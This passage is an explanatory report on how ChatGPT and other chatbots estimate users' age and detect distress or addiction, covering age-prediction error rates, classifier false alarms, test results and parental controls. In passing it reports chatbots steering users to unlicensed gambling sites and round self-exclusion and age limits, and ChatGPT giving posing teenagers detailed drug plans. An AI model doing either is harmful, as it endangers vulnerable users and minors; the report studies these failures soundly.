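With these harm scores, a user who is 30% likely to be a minor should get the teen answer about the bookmaker and the adult answer about the equation. But OpenAI describes a single age category for the whole account, so the same cut-off has to apply to every question. If a user asks 95 homework questions for every five about bookmakers, the total harm from treating a minor as an adult is 95 × 1 + 5 × 90 = 545, and the total harm from treating an adult as a minor is 95 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 240. The cut-off for the account is then 240 / 785, or about 0.31, compared with 0.67 if the user asked only homework questions.

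Adults whom OpenAI wrongly places in teen mode can leave it by verifying their age, which makes the mistake less harmful and supports a low cut-off. This argument is weaker for people who have no accepted document or won't send a selfie. There is no comparable way to correct the mistake of missing a minor, who has no reason to complain. OpenAI also shows no ads to accounts that it predicts belong to minors, so it loses revenue on every restricted adult who would otherwise see them. That gives the company a commercial reason to prefer a higher cut-off than users' interests alone would suggest, though there is no evidence that it has acted on this.

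The formula also holds only if teen mode is good for the minors in it. If teen mode withheld the warning about alprazolam and alcohol from a 15-year-old, correctly identifying him as a minor would have a downside too.

### What small error rates do to a million accounts

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10% belong to minors. Its software catches 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

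| | Minors | Adults | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in teen mode | 88,000 | 45,000 | 133,000 |
| Treated as adults | 12,000 | 855,000 | 867,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software misses 12,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. About a third of the accounts in teen mode (45,000 of 133,000) belong to adults, although the software classifies 95% of adults correctly. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults puts many of them in teen mode.

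Overall, the software classifies 94.3% of accounts correctly. Software that called everyone an adult would be correct for 90% of accounts while missing every minor, so an accuracy figure means little without both error rates.

The round figure of 10% is probably close to the actual share of ChatGPT users who are under 18. The Wall Street Journal put their number at about 100 million a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's total at over 1 billion weekly users as of September 2026.

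Some teenagers give their real age and go into teen mode without prediction, so minors must make up a smaller share of the accounts that depend on it. If half of the 100,000 minors give their real age, the software has to find the other 50,000 among 900,000 adults. At the same error rates, it catches 44,000 of those minors and still flags 45,000 adults, so just over half of the people it puts in teen mode are adults. That proportion rises as more teenagers give their real age at sign-up.

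A developer could also lower the cut-off. If this raised the share of minors caught from 88% to 95% and the share of adults flagged from 5% to 12%, the chatbot in the original example would catch another 7,000 minors and restrict another 63,000 adults, or nine adults for each extra minor. The change would be worth making only if missing a minor is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult. The formula gives the same answer, because one in ten of the 70,000 newly flagged accounts belongs to a minor, and a ratio of nine gives a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

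In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, adults would make up a larger share of flagged speakers if fewer of the speakers were minors. Half the speakers in their test set were minors, and only 6.4% of those flagged were adults. With the same error rates and 10% minors, about 38% of those flagged would be adults. For the language model with a direct prompt, the share would be about 65%.

### What is known about ChatGPT's own errors

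OpenAI says on its help page that "Age prediction is not perfect." The public does not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, according to Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in August 2026. Logged-out users are a particular problem because most of the signals OpenAI names are tied to an account.

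The only figure to emerge came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. The article was about OpenAI's planned adult mode, which would have relied on the system to keep minors away from erotica. Other outlets' accounts of the article differ slightly on how long the problem lasted. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the rate applied "at one point", and The Decoder says "at times", while Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives no such qualification. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. Engadget's account of that reply contains no alternative figure.

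Engadget and The Decoder conclude that the error could have exposed millions of minors to erotic chats. Twelve per cent of 100 million is 12 million, but that assumes every minor could be identified only by age prediction. If only one in ten had given an adult's birth date, the number would be 1.2 million. The reports don't specify which minors the 12% refers to.

They also don't say what share of adults the same setting restricted. Without that figure, the 12% is hard to judge, because OpenAI could have brought it down to zero by putting everyone in teen mode. The 12% also describes an earlier version of the model, which OpenAI says it keeps refining.

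Even OpenAI can measure how often it mistakes adults for minors more easily than how often it mistakes minors for adults. When restricted adults verify their age, the company learns that its prediction was wrong, but missed minors have no reason to reveal themselves. OpenAI could test the model on teenagers who gave their real age, with that age hidden from the model, but teenagers who lie about their age may use the chatbot differently. An internal figure such as the 12% may therefore not account for teenagers who lie, the users that age prediction is meant to find.

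ChatGPT has wrongly restricted some adults since the launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers were put in teen mode, and that complaints had begun during testing a couple of months earlier. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects may be to blame. That is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's list of signals, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Some users objected more to the way of correcting the mistake than to the mistake itself. One wrote on Reddit that it was a "Great way to force people to upload selfies."

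These complaints show that the error happens but give little indication of how often, because different error rates could each produce many angry forum posts. If ChatGPT has around 900 million adult users a week, a 1% error rate would affect 9 million people, and a 5% rate would affect 45 million.

### A week of trying to look 13

Common Sense Media tested the system in the weeks after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Its testers set up several accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as a young adolescent might. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework, starting puberty, and needing a parent's permission or a lift. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into teen mode or asked the testers to verify their age.

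The testers then said outright that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT took this into account in its replies. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." But the account stayed in the adult category, so the system that chooses the rules did not act on the age that the model had used in its replies.

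A system that misses only 12% of minors would probably have caught at least one of the three accounts. If each account had an independent 12% chance of escaping detection, the chance that all three escaped would be 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1 in 580. The accounts weren't really independent, since the same organisation ran them all in much the same way, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation.

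Delay is a better explanation, because OpenAI promises no deadline for a prediction and the system may need weeks of activity before it changes an account's category. Fowler replies that seven days is already a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. He is right that a slow system leaves children unprotected while it works, but a one-week test can't show whether the system is slow or never works.

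OpenAI lists only "general topics" among its signals, which may also matter. If the predictor receives a summary such as "school" or "health", the sentence "I am 13" may never reach it. That would be better for privacy, and it would explain why ChatGPT could discuss the user's age without changing the rules. Or the testers may have unintentionally looked like adults, for example through a stated age of 19 that the predictor weighted heavily.

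None of these explanations fits well with OpenAI's statement that it chooses teen mode when it has incomplete information. An account with a week of history and many questions about middle school seems a clear case for caution. Perhaps OpenAI treats the stated age as complete information until other evidence outweighs it. If so, the default protects far fewer minors than it appears to.

The test used a handful of accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area and run by adults pretending to be children. It can't show how often minors are missed, and it provides no evidence about adults who are wrongly restricted. But it does show that someone can try hard to be recognised as 13 and still not be after a week, and no figure from OpenAI contradicts this.

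An earlier audit, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), suggests that chatbots commonly recognise a child but don't act on it. It ran 1,050 automated conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. It used messages that a child of five, seven, nine or eleven might send, with spelling to match, and asked the chatbot after each one how old it thought the user was. All the conversations took place without an account, so they did not test OpenAI's age prediction.

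When a message stated the child's age, birthday or school year, the chatbots identified the user as under 13 in 93% of separate conversations, and in 99% when the statement followed other clues in a longer conversation. They did so in 19% of cases when given a single indirect clue, such as a favourite television programme, and in 42% after six such clues in the same conversation. No chatbot ended a conversation with a user it had identified as under 13, although all five companies barred children under 13 from their services, except that Google allowed them to use accounts supervised by parents.

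The low figures for indirect clues understate how well the chatbots would do in a system with a limit of 18. The audit tested them against the threshold of 13 in American privacy law, so it counted a guess of 14 for an 11-year-old as a mistake. That guess would still correctly place the user under 18 for teen mode. When the messages suggested a teenager, the chatbots guessed an age from 13 to 17 in 78% of separate conversations and in 87% of checks in longer ones.

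The audit calls this behaviour "willful ignorance", but the experiment can't show that it was intentional. A chatbot with no tool for blocking a user will continue the conversation whatever it has worked out about their age. Some of the audit's examples are odd, though. In one, ChatGPT worked out from a birthday in July 2020 that a user was five, then put the user's age at 16 in the next exchange.

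### Estimating age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to AI systems instead of typing, so a developer might try to estimate their age from their voice. OpenAI doesn't list voice among its signals. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested whether general-purpose models that accept audio could estimate age from speech.

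Researchers tested models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia on recordings of 278 American children aged roughly 5 to 11. For each clip, they asked three times whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. Every child was under 13, so any "yes" was a mistake.

Between 2.5% and 42.5% of answers put the child over 13, depending on the model and the type of recording. The researchers chose 5% as the maximum error rate for an effective age check because no regulation sets one. Only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and recording met that limit. Error rates were generally higher for short clips. The rate for OpenAI's model was 2.5% on clips of about 30 seconds and 42.5% on six-second clips from the same children.

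A speaker's voice carries information about age. When the researchers replaced the 30-second recordings with written transcripts, the Google and OpenAI models estimated that these 8- to 11-year-olds were over 13 more than half the time. With the audio, the rates were 11.6% for Google and 2.5% for OpenAI. Many voice products still turn speech into text before a language model receives it, which removes the best evidence of the speaker's age.

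An age check that users can retry is much easier to pass than its error rate for a single attempt suggests. In one set of tests with background noise, Google's model wrongly judged children to be over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers. But it had 27 chances to judge each child, and it made that mistake at least once for 67.9% of them.

The researchers also came across three faults that produced no warning of any kind:

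- A software library encoded the audio twice, so Google's model received an unreadable string. It still returned confident ages, with an average of 36.8 for children whose real average was 7.4, and described the mature voices it had supposedly heard. After an update to the library, its estimate for one seven-year-old went from 48 to 7.
- OpenAI retired its audio model in May 2026, while the study was under way. The replacement refused all 924 requests to judge whether a child was over 13. A company that had tested its age check on the old model would have learned nothing about the new one.
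- The models contradicted themselves. In 3.2% of paired answers, a model said that a speaker was not over 13 but was over 18. On one set of clips, Nvidia's model put 39.5% of speakers over 13 when asked yes or no, but only 8.9% when asked for a number.

The error rate also depends heavily on how a product treats refusals. OpenAI's old model judged children to be over 13 in 42.5% of its answers on the six-second clips, but it answered only about a third of the time. The error rate falls to 14.7% if a product treats every refusal as a sign of a child, and rises to 80.1% if it treats every refusal as a sign of an adult. OpenAI's policy of choosing teen mode when in doubt corresponds to the 14.7%, which looks much better for minors. But it would also put adults in teen mode when the model declined to judge their voices. Stewart and colleagues tested no adults, so we can't tell from their study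 how many this would affect.

The error rate drops below 3% in ten of the twelve combinations if a product treats a speaker as 13 or over only when the model answers "yes" to the question about 13 and also estimates an age of at least 13. Retries weaken this check too. On the short clips, 23.6% of children got past Nvidia's model at least once in three attempts.

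## How does a chatbot notice distress, addiction or another vulnerability?

A system can estimate a user's age over weeks, but distress may last only an evening, so a chatbot has to detect it during the conversation, usually from the conversation alone.

Both the chatbot and a separate classifier can detect signs of distress. Developers train the chatbot to respond carefully when a user seems to be in trouble. The classifier, often a small model, can trigger action outside the conversation, such as a review by trained staff. Either can work while the other fails, as the Raines allege happened with their son.

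### One message or the whole conversation

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he doesn't expect to be around by the summer, and an hour later asks who might take in an old dog at short notice. Given his earlier message, the question is a warning sign, because people planning suicide sometimes give away pets and belongings. A classifier that scores each message separately won't flag the question.

Common Sense Media (2025) criticised chatbots for this kind of failure in its assessment of mental health support for teenagers. It said that they process messages independently and don't recognise when several symptoms add up to a crisis. Modern chatbots don't literally process messages independently, because they receive the earlier messages along with each new one. But a model can still give too little weight to the remark about the summer.

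Anthropic's tests from late 2025 suggest the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time when a single message showed clear risk. In tests with several turns, it did so 86% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time. The longer tests also penalised Claude for refusing too much or being overbearing, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic then had its models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%.

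OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how the company trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of risk when it answers a later request. It also introduces *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a specialised model writes about earlier conversations. If the man mentioned the summer on Monday and asked about the dog in a new chat on Thursday, a summary could connect the two. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

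The company reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate in its announcement, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries presumably contain mistakes, and one that wrongly records suicidal intent could make later answers needlessly cautious.

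### What counts as a sign

OpenAI works from what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to the kinds of sensitive conversation and to good and bad answers in each. The guides in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) cover three areas:

- psychosis, mania and other severe mental health symptoms
- suicide and self-harm
- emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations

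The 2026 work on context also covers harm to others.

Anthropic's published account covers only suicide and self-harm. Its classifier is meant to detect moments when support might be useful, not just people at risk. According to Anthropic, it also flags people who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction in which suicide is a significant theme. A novelist working on such a scene may therefore see a list of helplines, which isn't an error by Anthropic's definition.

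Experts disagree about how to judge these conversations. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular answers were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating answers rather than diagnosing users, but people who label conversations to train a classifier will probably disagree in similar ways. A claim that a classifier catches 90% of crises therefore depends on whose labels are treated as correct.

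### What happens after a flag

On Claude.ai, a flag brings up a banner that directs the user to a trained person by chat or phone, or to other resources in the user's country. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries, supplies the list of resources. Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. When testers from Common Sense Media (2026) signalled a crisis, Claude offered these resources and kept offering them even if the testers pushed back or changed the subject.

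ChatGPT can also pass the conversation to a different model. In 2025, OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, because its tests showed that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that OpenAI soon changed the plan, so that conversations from users who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would go to GPT-5 Instant for a quicker reply. OpenAI has since replaced those models.

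A flag can also lead to a message to someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who has to accept the role. It works in this order:

1. Software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
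3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, as with alerts to parents. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short notice that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. The notice contains no chat details.

An adult has to set up Trusted Contact in advance, so the man with the dog may well have nobody for ChatGPT to notify.

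### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. The Decoder converted them into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 1.2 million |
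| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the share of messages uses a looser definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI has not updated these percentages in its later announcements on the subject. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and that number has since passed a billion. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning, but it may have shifted because both the users and the chatbot have changed.

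The estimates are also fragile, and OpenAI warns that with such rare events small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. Suppose the 0.15% were simply the share of users that a classifier flagged, and that it caught 90% of real cases but also flagged 0.1% of everyone else. If x is the true share, then

0.9x + 0.001(1 − x) = 0.0015

which gives x ≈ 0.00056, or 0.056%. That is a little over a third of the reported figure, or about 450,000 people out of 800 million. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it corrected its estimates for false alarms.

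### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations:

| | Crisis | No crisis | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags (900 of 10,890) are correct, even though the classifier is reasonably accurate, because harmless conversations outnumber crises by 999 to one. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

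A larger share of flags is wrong when the classifier scores single messages, because most messages in a troubled conversation are ordinary. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. At the same error rates, the classifier would catch 450 of those and flag 9,995 harmless messages, so about 4% of its flags would be right.

False alarms also add up for each user. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who has 100 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a crime writer will trigger far more false alarms than someone who asks only about football.

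Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the chatbot does when it flags someone. If it shows a helpline banner, about 11 people see one they don't need for each person in crisis who sees one. Most people would accept that, since a banner takes a second to dismiss. But if the chatbot alerts a relative instead, about 11 relatives are frightened needlessly for each justified alert, which few people would accept.

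Human review makes alerts more accurate but slower. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real crises and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, they send 810 correct alerts and about 500 mistaken ones, so 62% of the alerts are correct. The reviewers have to read 10,890 cases, and the number of missed crises rises from 100 to 190.

### Tests with simulated users

A test with a fixed script can't show how a conversation develops when the chatbot's answers affect what the user writes next. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was introducing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Software plays the user, reacting to each answer and trying to draw out bad responses. The older tests graded only the final answer, while the new ones check every answer and measure what share comply with OpenAI's policies.

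In tests of the August 2026 update, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol largely comparable to the previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on mental health and emotional reliance, but worse on self-harm. The drop on self-harm was statistically significant, so it was unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still have been small. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

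Both results may be right. The simulations concentrate on hard cases that rarely occur in ordinary use, and ChatGPT has safeguards outside the model that may catch some of its mistakes.

But an online experiment can easily miss a real change when the event is rare. Suppose OpenAI gave the old model to a million users and the new one to another million for a week. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be about 1,500 people in each group. If the old model responded badly to 2% of them and the new one to 3%, bad responses would rise by 50%, from 30 people to 45. Yet chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 17. OpenAI hasn't said how many users its experiments included, so the lack of an observed increase is weaker evidence than it sounds that the new model is no worse.

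### Does any developer look for gambling or drug problems?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly described a system that detects problem gambling or drug dependence and then changes a chatbot's later answers. OpenAI's three areas of mental health work don't include addiction, and neither does Anthropic's account of its classifier. OpenAI named biology and cyber safety, but not addiction, as areas where it might extend its work on context. A chatbot may still respond well to someone who mentions an addiction, since its general training covers the subject.

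Tulane University's *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment by a CNET reporter. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave him tips without mentioning the problem. Yumei He, who teaches management science at Tulane, suggested that the models probably gave more weight to the first request than to the question about problem gambling. If so, a user who mentioned the problem before asking for any tips might get a more careful answer.

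This was one reporter's test of two chatbots, and the developers have since replaced the models. OpenAI's 2026 work on context addresses the same weakness, which is that chatbots may not adjust a later answer in light of an earlier message, but it covers only self-harm and harm to others.

Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and elsewhere used a more systematic method in *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*. They wrote nine prompts based on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire that asks, for example, whether someone has returned another day to try to win back lost money. They gave the prompts to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and had experienced gambling treatment professionals assess the answers. This method tests how well a chatbot responds to a sign of trouble when it comes up, but not whether the chatbot still takes that sign into account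 when the user asks for tips ten minutes later, which was the failure in the CNET experiment.

The questionnaire suggests signs a gambling classifier could look for, since people express them in messages such as "I need to win back what I lost yesterday," which is fairly plain evidence. The base rate would also be higher than for suicidal crises, because gambling problems are much more common among people who ask for betting tips. Suppose 5% of such people have a problem, and a mediocre classifier catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 people, it flags 350 correctly and 475 wrongly, so 42% of its flags are right. These rates are invented, but they show that a classifier much weaker than the one in the crisis example could be right far more often when it flags someone. A false alarm would also do little harm if it only added a sentence about deposit limits.

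In some cases the request makes the problem obvious. *Self-exclusion* schemes let people who have trouble with gambling ban themselves from betting sites. Britain's free scheme, GAMSTOP, covers every licensed online operator. Someone who asks for a casino that isn't on GAMSTOP has quite possibly signed up to it and now wants to get round it. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports on two weeks of tests with seven chatbots in ten European countries. Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed gambling sites and ways round self-exclusion schemes and age restrictions. The developer needs a rule against answering such requests and a model that follows it, since a better classifier would hardly help here.

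There is even less evidence on drugs. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as vulnerable teenagers and made harmful requests to ChatGPT on subjects that included drug use. PBS reported that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised plan. The researchers classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. But there seems to be no published test in which an adult discloses a dependence and later asks for something that the dependence makes riskier.

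Such a test would need to check what the chatbot adds as well as what it withholds. If a woman says she has taken alprazolam every day for a year and asks how to stop, the most important thing to tell her is that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so she should reduce the dose with a doctor's help. A chatbot that avoided the subject because it noticed her dependence would leave her in more danger.

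### What a bookmaker knows and a chatbot doesn't

Britain requires licensed gambling operators to look for signs of harm. Online operators must monitor customers from the moment they open an account, using at least the kinds of indicator listed in the Gambling Commission's code. A chatbot has no betting records, so it has to rely on what users tell it.

| Indicators for British online operators | What a chatbot may have instead |
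|---|---|
| Amount spent and patterns of spending | Losses the user chooses to mention |
| Time spent gambling | Times at which the user asks about betting |
| Gambling behaviour, such as chasing losses | The user's own description of a losing run |
| Contact from the customer | The whole conversation, often more candid than a message to a bookmaker |
| Use of tools such as deposit limits | Questions about how to lift a limit or get round self-exclusion |
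| Account details, such as changes of payment method | Usually nothing |

Operators must also act on these signs, by steps ranging from reducing marketing to closing the account. Since February 2025, they have had to check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. No equivalent rule requires chatbot developers to look for any of these signs.

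Matt, an American teacher whose story appears on Rep. Salinas's congressional website, illustrates the difference. He taught over Zoom from home during the pandemic, had a lot of free time during the working day, and found gambling especially hard to control because he loved sports. A bookmaker's records would show a bet at 10.40 on a Tuesday morning and another soon after. If Matt then asked a chatbot about that evening's basketball, it could not tell him from any other fan.

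The chatbot might have information that the bookmaker doesn't, though. A user may tell it about their debts, or about a partner who hasn't found out. Betting records don't show these things until the user runs out of money.

In the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*, a researcher named Shakeri warns that gambling operators could repurpose models built to detect risky behaviour to find the customers who respond most to promotions. These customers might well include the people the models were meant to protect. A chatbot company that earned money from betting adverts would be tempted to do the same.

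### How companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' own responses, rather than a classifier, in about 47,000 turns of conversation. Users of Character.AI and Replika, which people use for companionship, donated some of these. The rest came from 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks to a research chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. That chatbot remembered earlier sessions and ran with minimal instructions, so its behaviour may differ from ChatGPT's.

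A language model sorted each user turn into one of five states, such as distress with an outside cause, distress from within, or a request for help. It sorted each reply into one of seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, and a group that combined disagreement, boundary-setting and referral to outside help. The researchers then estimated how likely each reply was in each state:

π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

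Here s is the user's state, a is the type of reply, and Q is a score that the researchers inferred from the conversations, taking into account how users tended to react next. A higher score means that the chatbot was more likely to reply that way. The scores describe the chatbot's behaviour but can't show why its developer built it that way.

When users expressed distress from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Over the four weeks, the estimated chance that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question about distress from within fell by about eight points a week, while boundary-setting and referrals became more common. For distress with an outside cause, the chance of a follow-up question fell by about 6.5 points a week. A simpler count of the replies confirmed the decline for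 distress with an outside cause, but the drop for distress from within was not statistically significant.

Chu and colleagues interpret the decline in questions as gradual disengagement. Memory could also explain part of it, since a chatbot that already knows about a user's divorce has less to ask. But questions are the main way to find out whether someone is in danger, so the decline matters if it also happens in commercial products. When users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 also asked them fewer questions, by 27 points. Replika, by contrast, asked such users more questions about distress from within.

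The study found some differences by age, but no steady trend. When GPT-4.1 users asked for help, those aged 28 to 36 were 28 points less likely to get advice than younger users and 30 points less likely than older users. The youngest and oldest groups hardly differed. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, and none of the age differences passed their strictest statistical test. The differences could also reflect what people of different ages wrote about. All the users were between 18 and 76, so the study can't show whether these chatbots treat a distressed 15-year-old differently from an adult.

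## Do teen modes and parental controls do what they promise?

A teen mode can fail even when ChatGPT correctly identifies a user's age. The chatbot may break its stricter rules, or follow them but leave out help that a teenager needs. Parental controls can also fail if an alert never reaches the parent. In 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media each tested how ChatGPT treats users identified as under 18.

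### What parents can control and what they can't see

A parent and a teenager must link their accounts before the parent can change anything. Either can send the invitation, by phone number or email, and the other must accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent can link with several teenagers, but a teenager with only one parent or guardian. While the accounts are linked, the teenager can't change the settings the parent manages.

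| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Makes ChatGPT more cautious on some subjects | On |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at times the parent chooses | Off |
| Study hours | Starts new chats in Study mode at times the parent chooses | Off |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use what it remembers about the teenager | On in most places |
| Model training | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's chats to improve its models | On |
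| Voice and image generation | Lets the teenager use these features | On |

Parents can also switch off health features and some tools that go online. None of the settings deals specifically with gambling, alcohol, drugs or weapons. The closest is the sensitive content setting, and OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* lists examples that include gore, risky viral challenges and roleplay. A mother can't tell ChatGPT to speak frankly about alcohol with her 17-year-old, or to avoid the subject of betting because the boy's father is a gambling addict.

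Parents can't read their teenager's ChatGPT conversations or watch them in real time, and OpenAI's support staff won't hand over a transcript even after an alert. There is a good reason for this: a 15-year-old who expects his father to read the chat may not ask whether it is safe to drink after taking alprazolam. But it also means parents can't check ChatGPT's answers.

Teenagers can easily get around some of the controls. Common Sense Media found that a teenager can avoid quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device. Study hours are even easier to avoid, because the teenager only has to delete the "@study" that ChatGPT puts at the start of a message. Either the parent or the teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent when a teenager does this, but the parent can no longer control the settings or receive alerts.

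The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or over. If that identification is wrong, a 16-year-old loses both the teen rules and the alerts. OpenAI notifies the parent and says that someone who left the teen mode too soon can verify their age, but a 16-year-old who doesn't want the controls has little reason to do so.

Many families may never link accounts. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls, particularly on social media, don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. In August, they asked how many parents and teenagers had linked their ChatGPT accounts. If only one in ten teenagers had a linked account, even a perfect alert system would miss nine in ten crises.

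### Which dangers trigger an alert?

OpenAI's alerts to linked parents cover serious concerns about self-harm, behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating, and accounts it permanently closes over conversations about acts of violence. It is gradually adding notices when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence. OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on 18 August 2026, but Common Sense Media says they did not start until 10 September.

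The alerts about violence are the only ones likely to involve firearms. OpenAI says they aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. A 15-year-old who asks how to store his grandfather's rifle shouldn't trigger one.

The published rules do not list drugs, alcohol or gambling as reasons for an alert. A boy could tell ChatGPT that he drinks before school every morning, or that he has lost $2,000 betting with his mother's card, and neither would qualify.

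The case for leaving these subjects out of parental alerts is that teenagers would stop asking about them if their parents could be told. Many teenagers drink, and some would go without safety advice if a question about alcohol could alert their parents. Parents would also get far more alerts and might start to ignore them.

The omission is harder to defend in an emergency. Suppose a girl writes from a party that she has taken several pills, has been drinking, and can't stay awake. She has no wish to harm herself, but she is in as much danger as someone who took the pills for that purpose. A reviewer might treat her message as a self-harm concern, though OpenAI's list doesn't require it. Even then, an alert that takes an hour would probably come too late. She needs ChatGPT to tell her, or whoever is with her, to call an ambulance.

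### Do the alerts arrive?

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens on 7 October 2026. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after.

To find out what triggers an alert, its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, gave each a teenager's age and linked it to a parent's account before starting any conversation. They then played one of four teenagers, who were dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm, restrictive eating or purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers spoke openly about the danger from the first few exchanges. They received no alerts from any of the accounts.

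The institute did get four alerts in its wider tests, from two accounts that it had used for weeks.

| | Account used before the launch | Account used after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Time taken | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message | Within the hour |

The alerts came faster after the launch. However, the two later ones did not show when the worrying conversation took place, so a parent who reads such an alert the next day can't tell whether their child was in danger last night or last week. ChatGPT also sent no more alerts as the testers kept writing about the same dangers.

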